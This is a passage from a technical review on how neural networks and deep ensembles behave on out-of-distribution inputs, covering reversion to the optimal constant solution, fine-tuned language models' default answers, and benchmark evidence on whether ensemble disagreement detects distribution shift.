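Theory doesn't establish what a network of ordinary size does on unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence for reversion comes from experiments. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and measured the distance between their predictions and the OCS as the inputs became more OOD. The distance shrank in most of their tests. They examined each network's predictions separately, so the results are only indirect evidence about ensembles.

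### Eight datasets and three losses

The shifts ranged from artificial noise and blur to differences between real populations. BREEDS, in the fourth row, supplies two of the eight datasets.

| Training data | Shifted data | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images with synthetic corruptions of growing strength | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions; sketches | ResNet50 |
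| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS, living and non-living things | The same classes, but different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Skin-lesion images | Images of patients from other countries | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace portraits, labelled by age | Portraits with Gaussian blur | VGG-style network |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |

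The image networks are all convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The compact language model DistilBERT is the only transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. The evidence on transformers therefore comes only from the Amazon reviews.

The experiments used three losses. On the six datasets with class labels, some networks were trained with cross-entropy to predict class probabilities. Others were trained with squared error to predict rewards: +1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the OCS for these rewards is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for choosing any class and 0 for abstaining. On the two datasets with numerical labels, the networks were trained with a Gaussian likelihood loss to predict a mean and a standard deviation.

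Kang and colleagues measured how far each evaluation set lay from the training data by training a separate classifier to tell the two apart. For images, they used a linear classifier on the features of a pre-trained ResNet18. The OOD score of an evaluation set is the average probability the classifier gives that the set's members came from the evaluation set. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

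Kang and colleagues measured the distance to the OCS as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's prediction from the OCS, averaged over the evaluation set. For the reward networks, they used the average squared difference. They repeated every experiment over five training runs and plotted the standard deviation between runs. The distance fell as the OOD score rose with all three losses, with images and text, and with natural and synthetic shifts.

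### More than shrinking outputs

A simpler possible explanation for part of this result is that a network's outputs just shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs. All its logits would then become equal, and the softmax would give every class the same probability. With balanced classes, the OCS also gives every class the same probability, so results from cross-entropy networks cannot distinguish the two explanations.

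Gaussian networks can help distinguish outputs that fall back to a constant based on the training labels from outputs that simply shrink towards zero. Kang and colleagues trained Gaussian networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then tested them on increasingly rotated images of the digit 6 and increasingly noisy pictures of cars. As the shift grew, the predicted variance rose towards the variance of the training labels. If the outputs had simply shrunk, the predicted standard deviation would have fallen towards zero. This assumes the network outputs the standard deviation itself, as Kang and colleagues write it. Many implementations output the logarithm of the variance instead, and in those a shrinking output would raise a small variance towards 1.

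Testing the reward networks avoids this complication. On a familiar image, a good CIFAR-10 network predicts about +1 for one class and −4 for the other nine. On noisy pictures of cars, the predictions for every class moved towards −3.5, rather than towards 0 as they would have if the outputs had shrunk.

### Fading features and leftover biases

Kang and colleagues checked both parts of their explanation, the fading signal and the leftover constants, on a four-layer network for MNIST and a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10.

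They first measured the signal in a layer as the average squared length of Wφ, where φ denotes the features that enter the layer and W is the layer's weight matrix. They then divided the average on shifted inputs by the average on familiar inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell as they increased the rotation or noise, and the drop grew as the features passed through more layers.

The features also lined up less well with the weights. A trained weight matrix produces large outputs for inputs along a few directions, its top singular vectors, and small outputs for the rest. Kang and colleagues found that the share of φ's squared length along those top directions fell as the shift grew. This can shrink the output considerably even if the features keep their length. Suppose a matrix doubles the component along one direction and removes the rest. A feature vector of length 1 along that direction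 gives an output of length 2. If only a tenth of its squared length lies along that direction, the output has length 0.63.

Finally, they calculated what the network would output if the signal vanished at a late layer. They set Wφ to zero there, leaving only the layer's biases b, and computed the output g(σ(b)), where σ is the layer's activation function and g is the remaining layers. The result was close to the OCS in both a cross-entropy and a squared-error network.

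The same trends appeared in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and artistic renditions. Kang and colleagues also trained otherwise identical networks without normalisation, with layer normalisation, and with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples. All three gave similar results on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These measurements show that the features shrink and lose alignment as the predictions approach the OCS, but they are weaker evidence that the changes in the features cause the change in the predictions. A more direct test would restore the lost signal in an unfamiliar image and check whether the prediction moves away from the OCS.

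### Why the biases might hold the OCS

The definition of a bias doesn't require it to produce the best constant guess, but the earliest phase of training may explain why it does. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found through theory and experiments that networks learn the optimal constant solution (OCS) first and only then begin to distinguish between inputs.

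Their theory concerns deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices without any activation function in between. A two-layer network of this kind learns several patterns that link inputs to labels, each at its own speed. The strength a of a pattern at time t is

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ))

where s measures how strongly the pattern connects inputs with labels in the training data, d measures how strongly it is present in the inputs, a₀ is its strength at the start and τ is a time constant. The strength follows an S-shaped curve from a₀ to s/d. Because s multiplies t in the exponent, a pattern with twice the s takes roughly half as long to learn.

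The OCS corresponds to the pattern that links the average input to the average label. Rubruck and colleagues prove that, for data with enough symmetry, this pattern has the largest s, so the network learns it first. A bias strengthens the pattern because it acts like an extra input that always equals 1. The same effect appears in the neural tangent kernel, where a bias in the output layer adds the same constant for every pair of inputs, so a training step on any example moves all predictions together. This happens even if the bias starts at zero.

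Convolutional networks also passed through such a phase when they learned a task with hierarchical labels and MNIST digits as inputs. Their average output moved close to the average label, then away from it. Rubruck and colleagues found the same pattern with CIFAR-10 and celebrity photographs. People who practised a version of the task over three days showed a similar early bias, choosing the most general labels too readily.

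Convolutional networks without bias terms still moved towards the OCS on ordinary digits, because images of different digits have much in common. When Rubruck and colleagues removed this overlap by placing each class in its own part of a larger image, the early phase disappeared.

This last result matters for unfamiliar inputs because, in the linear theory, the OCS pattern contributes to a prediction in proportion to the overlap between the input and the average training input. A network without biases would not apply the pattern to an input with no such overlap, whereas a network that stores the constant in its biases would apply it to any input. But Rubruck and colleagues did not test predictions on OOD inputs, so the connection between early learning and later reversion is an inference.

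Language models seem to learn facts in a similar order. In experiments with biographies, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models first learn how common each attribute value is across all people, and only later learn facts about particular people. Between these two stages, they perform as well as a model can without knowing anything about specific individuals.

### Inputs that move predictions away from the OCS

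Kang and colleagues report two cases where their hypothesis clearly fails. In the first, they altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but their predictions were further from the OCS. The altered digits also produced larger features throughout the network. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack makes the features align more closely with the weights, which is the opposite of what they saw under rotation and noise.

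The other failure occurred without an attack. The network that predicted ages from UTKFace portraits reverted to the OCS when the pictures were blurry, but not when they contained impulse noise, which scatters isolated wrong pixels over an image. As the noise increased, the features became larger and the predicted ages rose, moving further from the OCS. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but they suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

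If this is right, the direction in which a prediction moves depends on how the shift changes the evidence the network uses. Blur removes fine detail, while impulse noise adds detail that resembles wrinkles. An OOD score cannot distinguish these cases, because it only measures how easily the new images can be recognised as different. The members of an ensemble would all have learned from the same portraits, so they could agree on an age that is too high because they all mistake noise for wrinkles, not because they revert to a constant.

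### Weaknesses in the measurements

The Amazon result is much weaker evidence than the others. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified OOD reviews. Mistakes are more common among uncertain predictions, so this selection alone can bring the average prediction closer to the OCS.

For example, suppose a calibrated classifier with two balanced classes gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of reviews and 0.60 on the other 10%. Its high-confidence mistakes make up 0.9% of all reviews, and its low-confidence mistakes make up 4%. The low-confidence reviews are therefore 82% of the mistakes but only 10% of all reviews. Keeping only the mistakes reduces the average distance to the OCS from 0.83 to 0.19 bits, even though the reviews come from the same distribution.

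The selection also violates the study's definition of covariate shift. Whether a review stays in the set depends on its label as well as its text, so the relation between text and label changes. DistilBERT was the only transformer tested, so the claim that transformers revert to a constant needs better evidence than this experiment provides.

A separate problem, which Kang and colleagues note, is that the distance measure is informative only if the evaluation sets have similar label distributions. Suppose that 90% of the training labels are A and 10% are B, and that a classifier is always right and completely certain. Its predictions lie 0.15 bits from the OCS for inputs of class A and 3.32 bits for inputs of class B, which averages 0.47 bits on the training distribution. On a new set that contains only class A, the average falls by two thirds, to 0.15 bits, even though no prediction has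 reverted to the OCS.

The OOD score can mislead as well. If an evaluation set consists of the training images that share some feature, such as a dark background, the separate classifier can easily recognise the set and give it a high score, even though the network would still perform well on it. The score also has a maximum of 1, so it cannot rank shifts that are all easy to detect.

Both axes of the main plots show averages over whole datasets. The average distance from the OCS can fall while some predictions remain far from it, and a method that flags unusual inputs has to work on individual inputs. When Kang and colleagues rotated digits step by step, the predictions approached the OCS even though the labels stayed the same, and none of these problems explains that result. But they do make the evidence from natural shifts less precise than it appears in the plots.

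### Later evidence on features and extrapolation

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report an apparent counterexample to this explanation. They compared the lengths of the final feature vectors in a range of ImageNet networks. Photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects outside ImageNet's classes, often produced longer vectors than ImageNet photographs did, while noise images usually produced shorter ones. Park and colleagues (2023) had found that OOD features are typically shorter, but Müller and Hein point out that that study relied mostly on simple networks and very long training.

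The two sets of measurements are not directly comparable because Kang and colleagues measured the features after multiplication by the next weight matrix, while Müller and Hein measured the features themselves. A long feature vector at right angles to the weights still produces a small output. The NINCO result therefore shows that unfamiliar images do not always have short features, but the network's output could still revert to a constant if the features align poorly with the weights.

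Müller and Hein also tested how well a network's highest class probability separates familiar from unfamiliar images. They set each network's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ImageNet images. On average, the 44 networks also accepted 66% of the images from OOD datasets close to ImageNet and 44% of those from more distant ones. The lower acceptance rate on distant images is consistent with reversion, but if reversion were nearly complete on those images, the networks would have accepted far fewer of them.

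*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) provides partial support for the alignment mechanism. The researchers trained networks on a sequence of tasks and tracked the average features of each class. For classes from past tasks that the network no longer trained on, the part of the average that lay in the space spanned by the current class averages soon fell to nearly zero. The same was true of classes the network had not yet seen. They also prove that, in an idealised late stage of training, features being at right angles to this space is equivalent to the predictions having higher entropy.

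They measured class averages, and individual images can behave differently. If two images have features of +3 and −3 along a direction that the classifier uses, their average is zero, but the classifier may be confident about each. The theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues allows for this, because it predicts that the average shrinks to zero while some spread around it remains.

The clearest counterexamples come from regression with few input variables. On building energy data, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that a deep ensemble continued the trend of its training data beyond their range, while a Gaussian process turned back towards its prior mean. This is consistent with limiting the reversion hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs.

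The growth that Rocha and colleagues saw in a GELU network fitted to x² was typical of such networks. The output grew without limit in both directions in 14 of 15. In the remaining one, every hidden unit had a positive input weight, so they all switched off as x became very negative and the output returned to the final bias, which need not equal the OCS. This network also had the worst fit among those of its size, so its return to a constant was a side effect of poor training.

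### Default answers of fine-tuned language models

Language models can also fall back to a default, but the default depends on their training in a different way. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that has already learned from a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of questions and answers. The model knows enough to answer some of these questions, while others are unfamiliar to it. The researchers propose that it learns one blind guess for all the unfamiliar ones,

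P_unf = arg min over P of Σ L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. This is the formula for the OCS, restricted to part of the data.

They tested the idea by changing only the answers to the unfamiliar training examples. In a multiple-choice test with options A to D, all four letters were correct equally often in one model's training data. In another's, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the second towards 50% B and 50% C.

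Whether the default is cautious therefore depends on the fine-tuning data. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, a model fine-tuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. A third model was fine-tuned on the same number of "I don't know" answers, spread over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity.

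Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of target answers, gave matching results. In one version of the multiple-choice task, a correct answer scored 2 points, and a wrong answer or an abstention scored −3. A random guess among four options then scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0 points, the model abstained on unfamiliar questions.

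These experiments give stronger evidence for a causal claim than the image experiments do, because the researchers deliberately changed the default and the models' behaviour changed accordingly. They measured unfamiliarity by how badly the original model answered a question, which mixes missing knowledge with confident errors. But this limitation cannot explain why models given different target answers moved towards different defaults on the same test questions.

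Several models fine-tuned in this way on the same examples should share a default. If that default is a broad distribution and answers are sampled from it, the models may still give different answers. These differences would reflect member uncertainty, since the underlying distributions could be identical.

### What reversion does to an ensemble

Kang and colleagues did not measure disagreement in ensembles. Their five training runs could have served as ensemble members, but the standard deviation they plot measures how much the average distance to the OCS varied between runs, not whether the runs made the same predictions. With two balanced classes, predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for class A are equally far from the OCS of 50:50, even though they favor opposite classes.

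The implications for ensembles are deduced from these results on single networks. Members of a deep ensemble share an optimal constant solution (OCS), so they stop disagreeing when they fully revert to it. The loss function then determines whether their predictions still give any other warning that the input is out of distribution.

| Loss | Prediction of every member after full reversion | Member uncertainty | Disagreement |
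|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Label frequencies | Entropy of the label frequencies | 0 |
| Gaussian likelihood | Mean and variance of the labels | Variance of the labels | 0 |
| Squared error | Mean of the labels | Not predicted | 0 |

A cross-entropy ensemble with ten balanced classes would have the maximum total uncertainty, 3.32 bits, all of it member uncertainty. With either this ensemble or a Gaussian one, a user could detect out-of-distribution inputs by monitoring total uncertainty, but not by monitoring only disagreement.

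A squared-error ensemble would give no warning, and its prediction is an ordinary value from the middle of the training range. Rocha and colleagues remark that such a value attracts less suspicion than one far beyond the range. The reward networks are an exception among squared-error models because their OCS favours abstaining, which is the cautious action.

Giving each member a different random resample of the training data would barely change this. If there are 10,000 labels with a standard deviation of 10, the means of the resamples have a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Members that fully reverted to the means of their resamples would therefore differ by about one hundredth of the labels' standard deviation.

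The experiments mostly show partial rather than complete reversion. Suppose that each member's predicted mean is a weighted average of the OCS, with weight r, and the mean it would have predicted without reversion, with weight 1 − r. The differences between members are then multiplied by 1 − r, and the variance of their means by (1 − r)². If this variance is 1 on familiar inputs and would be 4 on unfamiliar ones without reversion, an r of 0.5 brings it back to 1, so the variance no longer distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. With an r of 0.7, the variance on unfamiliar inputs is 0.36, and a squared-error ensemble appears more certain on them than on familiar inputs.

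A Gaussian ensemble with the same means would still flag the inputs as uncertain. Suppose that its members predict a variance of 2 on familiar inputs, that the training labels have a variance of 100, and that the predicted variance also moves 70% of the way towards the OCS. Member uncertainty then rises from 2 to 70.6. Disagreement falls from 1 to 0.36, but total variance still rises from 3 to about 71.

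## Benchmark tests of ensemble disagreement on images

On the standard image benchmarks, an ensemble's members disagree more on unfamiliar images, at least on average, whereas complete reversion would make them agree. The members also become less certain individually, and most of the debate about these benchmarks concerns whether disagreement adds any information beyond that individual uncertainty.

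### How ensembles earned their reputation

Much of deep ensembles' reputation for coping with shifted data comes from one large comparison. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks and several methods that need less computation than ensembles. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each.

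Their main measure of calibration was the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the predictions into groups of similar confidence and took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The table gives its median and upper quartile over the corrupted test sets. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a single number, chosen on familiar data. Dropout switches off random units during prediction and averages the results of many runs.

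| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the corruption grew stronger, but that of the ensembles worsened the least. Ensembles of five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

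Other methods beat ensembles on some tests. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, a variational method, which learns a probability distribution over the weights of one network, did better than ensembles. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced more than 60% of the categorical values in a dataset of advertising clicks with random ones, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles. This score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. In a genomics test that mixed 10 classes of bacteria from the training data with 60 new ones, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

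These scores depend only on the averaged prediction, so they do not measure disagreement. The benchmark shows that averaging several networks gives better probabilities on shifted images, but not that disagreement among the networks indicates a shift.

### Disagreement on clean, corrupted and unfamiliar images

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, report more recent figures that include disagreement itself. They trained ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary test images, the same images with the strongest level of corruption, and photographs of house numbers (SVHN), which belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

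They report the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is total uncertainty, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members, which is the mutual information this report uses to measure disagreement. Subtracting the divergence from the entropy gives member uncertainty. The values appear to be in natural units, in which ten equally likely classes have an entropy of 2.30.

| Test images | Accuracy | Total uncertainty | Member uncertainty | Disagreement | Disagreement as share of total |
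|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.136 | 0.099 | 0.037 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | 57.5% | 0.593 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 30% |
| House numbers | – | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.277 | 33% |

Disagreement rose almost fivefold on the corrupted images and more than sevenfold on the house numbers. The members were therefore far from complete reversion, which would have brought total uncertainty to 2.30 and disagreement to zero. But member uncertainty rose by nearly the same factor as disagreement, so disagreement's share of total uncertainty barely changed.

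The ensemble's uncertainty also did not rise enough to match its errors. Its error rate was about nine times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones, and its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206. If the ensemble was overconfident at every confidence level, it gave its predicted labels for corrupted images an average probability of about 78%, although only 57.5% of them were correct.

Zamyatin and colleagues also report that the ensemble separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.893 for a single network. Both figures use the highest class probability as the score, so they are evidence for the averaged prediction, not for disagreement. Part of the gain may also come from the ensemble's members being less confident from the start, since member uncertainty on clean images was 0.099, while the entropy of the separately trained single networks was 0.073.

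The study focuses on BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that saves parameters by having its members share most of their weights. Each layer has one shared weight matrix W, which member i multiplies entry by entry by a rank-one matrix rᵢsᵢᵀ, built from two short vectors of its own. A four-member BatchEnsemble has 11.2 million parameters, compared with 44.7 million for four separate networks.

The members were almost identical. Their disagreement was 0.002 on clean images, 0.008 on corrupted ones and 0.010 on house numbers, and their AUROC of 0.888 was close to that of a single network. In a small network trained on MNIST, the members gave nearly the same labels even to pictures of clothing, and their weight vectors were almost parallel. Epistemic uncertainty collapsed without reversion to the OCS, since total uncertainty on the house numbers was only 0.495.

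Wen and colleagues, who introduced BatchEnsemble in 2020, had reported much better results. They used larger networks and trained them longer, and Zamyatin and colleagues suspect the extra capacity explains most of the difference. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, found that the method matched deep ensembles on tabular and time series data.

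Ensembles with similar scores can differ greatly in how much their members disagree. In a test on California house prices, Blørstad and colleagues kept extreme values of two features out of the training data and put them in the test set. For both BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble, the average variance of the members' means was 0.001 on familiar data. On the shifted data, it rose to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble, although both had a mean squared error of only about 0.03. The deep ensemble had a slightly better NLL, but its greater disagreement did not correspond to higher error.

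### Comparing images with the same member uncertainty

Disagreement between ensemble members rises with their individual uncertainty, so a test of disagreement has to separate the two. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* for ten network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. If members disagree because the training data do not constrain their predictions on unfamiliar images, they should disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar one even when their individual uncertainty is the same.

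They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for a 50:50 one. Disagreement was the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. As with entropy, the two parts add up:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + Σₖ Varₘ(pₘₖ)

If one member gives class A a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, member uncertainty is 0.02 and disagreement is 0.48, which add up to 0.50.

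A small example shows why disagreement should be compared between images with similar member uncertainty. Suppose that member uncertainty is 0.1 on easy images and 0.5 on hard ones, and that disagreement is 0.02 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones, whether the images are familiar or shifted. If 10% of the familiar images are hard, their average disagreement is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. If 50% of the shifted images are hard, their average disagreement is 0.060, more than twice as high, only because a larger share of them are hard.

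The real ensembles behaved much like this example. Their members disagreed more on the shifted images overall, but when Abe and colleagues compared images with equal member uncertainty, the difference was usually a few per cent, statistically insignificant, or both. Some differences were larger on artificially corrupted images, such as for one DenseNet ensemble on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but these were not consistent across networks or datasets.

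The comparison can detect a separate signal when there is one. Abe and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process to points on a line, with noise that varied along the line. At the same noise level, its posterior variance was much higher outside the training range than inside it. The deep ensembles did not show this difference, which is a reason for caution about calling their disagreement "epistemic".

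Disagreement alone is enough to tell that the shifted images were harder on average, but it adds little if the members' average uncertainty is already known. The evidence covers only shifts that keep the training classes, such as newly collected photographs of the same ten kinds of object, so it doesn't show what happens when none of the available labels is right.

### Whether one larger network does as well

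Abe and colleagues also asked whether a larger network could replace the ensemble. They started from an exact relation between disagreement and the Brier score:

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = disagreement

The paper's main text reverses the two scores, but the appendix has them in the correct order. In the example of 0.99 and 0.01, if class A is correct, the members score 0.0002 and 1.9602, an average of 0.98, and the 50:50 ensemble scores 0.50. The difference, 0.48, is the disagreement, and it would be the same if class B were correct. Disagreement on an image is therefore exactly the improvement from averaging the members' predictions.

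They then compared this improvement with that of a larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4 had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. The image-by-image correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. This fits the theory of random-feature models, in which disagreement measures how much extra capacity would change a prediction.

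Ensembles had no special robustness to shift either. Researchers had already found that a network's accuracy on familiar images largely determines its accuracy on a given shifted set. Abe and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for many single networks and ensembles, and both kinds of model followed almost the same line. An ensemble's improvement on shifted images was about what its improvement on familiar images would suggest. The same pattern held for NLL, the Brier score and a measure of calibration, and for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

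The results of Ovadia and colleagues seem to contradict this. They doubled the number of filters in their single networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. They took this as evidence that the ensemble's advantage was not simply due to its size. But doubling the filters roughly quadruples a convolutional network's weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many as a single network. They also did not match the wider network to the ensemble in performance on familiar images. The two studies are compatible if a suitable single network can match an ensemble but widening a network often fails to produce one. Abe and colleagues recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model because training an equally good single network is not always easy.

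### Disagreement as a detector of unfamiliar images

A different test uses images from new classes, which the classifier cannot label correctly and the detector has to recognise. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 of the ImageNet classes. They tested them on nine OOD collections, ranging from photographs of similar but different objects to microscope images of tissue and random noise.

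The table gives averages over the nine collections. The last column is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar images. The energy score is −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of class k. It is high when all the logits are low.

| Score | AUROC | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.860 | 62% |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.882 | 58% |
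| Ensemble, member uncertainty | 0.881 | 57% |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.835 | 79% |
| Single network, energy | 0.886 | 48% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.902 | 43% |

Disagreement performed worst of these scores, and worse than a single network's entropy. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, a detector using disagreement accepted 90% of the OOD images, while one using a single network's entropy accepted 59%. Adding disagreement to member uncertainty, which gives total uncertainty, made almost no difference on average.

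Xia and Bouganis attribute the failure to the high uncertainty of individual members on OOD images. Members can disagree strongly only if they make confident predictions that conflict. With K classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed log₂ K bits, so disagreement cannot exceed log₂ K minus member uncertainty. With two classes, a member uncertainty of 0.9 bits leaves room for at most 0.1 bits of disagreement. With 200 classes, total uncertainty can reach 7.6 bits, so disagreement is much less restricted, but the same tendency appeared in the data. Partial reversion would produce this pattern, although Xia and Bouganis did not measure how close the predictions came to the OCS.

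They also compared familiar and OOD images with the same level of member uncertainty, as Abe and colleagues had done. Disagreement was again similar on both, although it was slightly higher on a set of textures, where it did help detection. The finding therefore extends to images from classes not seen in training.

The one clear exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Its images were selected because a trained ResNet made confident predictions on them, even though they belong to none of its classes. Other networks need not make the same mistakes. When they don't, the ensemble's members make confident but conflicting predictions, as its designers intended.

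Xia and Bouganis offer an explanation for why ensembles detect OOD images better than single networks that doesn't depend on disagreement. Each member's uncertainty score can itself serve as a detector. Different members miss different OOD images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors, just as averaging their predictions improves accuracy. This explanation applies to any score, and average energy did beat the energy of a single network.

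Disagreement does better on smaller images, though not consistently. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) used the variance across five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to detect out-of-distribution images. The AUROC was 0.877 for house numbers and 0.878 for objects from other classes, compared with 0.859 and 0.827 for the highest class probability of a single network. The comparison favours the ensemble, because the single network was only 87% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the ensemble was 95% accurate. Even so, the single network was better at detecting pure noise, with an AUROC of 0.914 against 0.893.

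### Agreement that predicts accuracy

Two networks agree on an image when they give it the same label, so measuring agreement doesn't require the correct labels. The share of images on which they agree can be very informative about the whole set. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used this share to estimate how accurate networks are on shifted data.

Baek and colleagues' method builds on the linear relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. The relation is closest to a straight line after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the value that has that share of a standard bell curve's area to its left. They found that the agreement of pairs of networks, transformed in the same way, also lies on a line. Whenever the accuracy line fits well, the agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept. They observed this across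 more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, including pairs with different designs. It did not hold for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, whose agreement followed a different line from their accuracy.

In the simplest form of the method, the user measures agreement between many pairs of networks on familiar images and on unlabelled shifted ones, fits a line, and uses it to estimate a network's shifted accuracy from its known accuracy on familiar images. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a transformed accuracy of 1.645, so the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives 87.9%. On datasets where both lines fit well, the full method had an average error of at most 2 percentage points.

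The relation did not hold on two datasets, Camelyon17 (images of cancer tissue) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras). On Camelyon17, networks with the same accuracy on familiar images had very different accuracies on shifted ones. A straight line explained only 26% of the variation in their accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement. Agreement stops following a line when accuracy does, so a user can notice the problem without labels. This safeguard is useful, but it rests on experiments rather than a proof.

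Later work has applied the method to foundation models, large networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adopts the method because it gave the best estimates of accuracy across several distribution shifts.

These results are consistent with disagreement's poor performance as a detector, because Baek and colleagues estimated one number for thousands of images, while a detector has to judge each image separately. In the example with easy and hard images, average disagreement correctly indicates that the shifted set contains more hard images, but disagreement still can't show whether a particular hard image is familiar.

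Agreement on labels also differs from agreement on probabilities. Suppose two members give class A probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. They choose different labels, so they count as disagreeing completely, but their mutual information is only about 0.0003 bits. Networks that have nearly reverted to a balanced OCS can therefore still choose different labels on many images. But if one class is much more common than the others, networks that have fully reverted would all choose that class and agree perfectly, however many of the labels were wrong.

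### Why large sub-ensembles agree

According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that disagreement shrinks as the networks in an ensemble get larger, even in simple fully connected networks. They called this the "epistemic uncertainty hole" and left the explanation to future work. In their experiments, OOD detection got much worse with network size for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not for networks trained on MNIST.

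Kirsch had noticed a similar effect in 2021 and proposes an explanation. It begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Each of these sub-ensembles contains M independently trained networks, and p̄ᵢ is the average prediction of sub-ensemble i. The proof that they stop disagreeing takes two lines:

1. As M grows, the law of large numbers brings every p̄ᵢ to the same limit, the average prediction over all possible training runs.
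2. The disagreement between sub-ensembles is the average divergence of the p̄ᵢ from their own average, so it tends to zero as they become equal.

The networks themselves have not changed, and neither has their disagreement with each other. Kirsch uses an exact identity to show where it goes:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between sub-ensembles + average disagreement within them

For example, suppose two networks give class A a probability of 0.99 and two others give it 0.01. The disagreement among all four is 0.92 bits. If each sub-ensemble contains one network of each kind, both give class A an average probability of 0.5, and the disagreement between them is zero. All 0.92 bits are then within the sub-ensembles, where comparing their averages cannot detect them.

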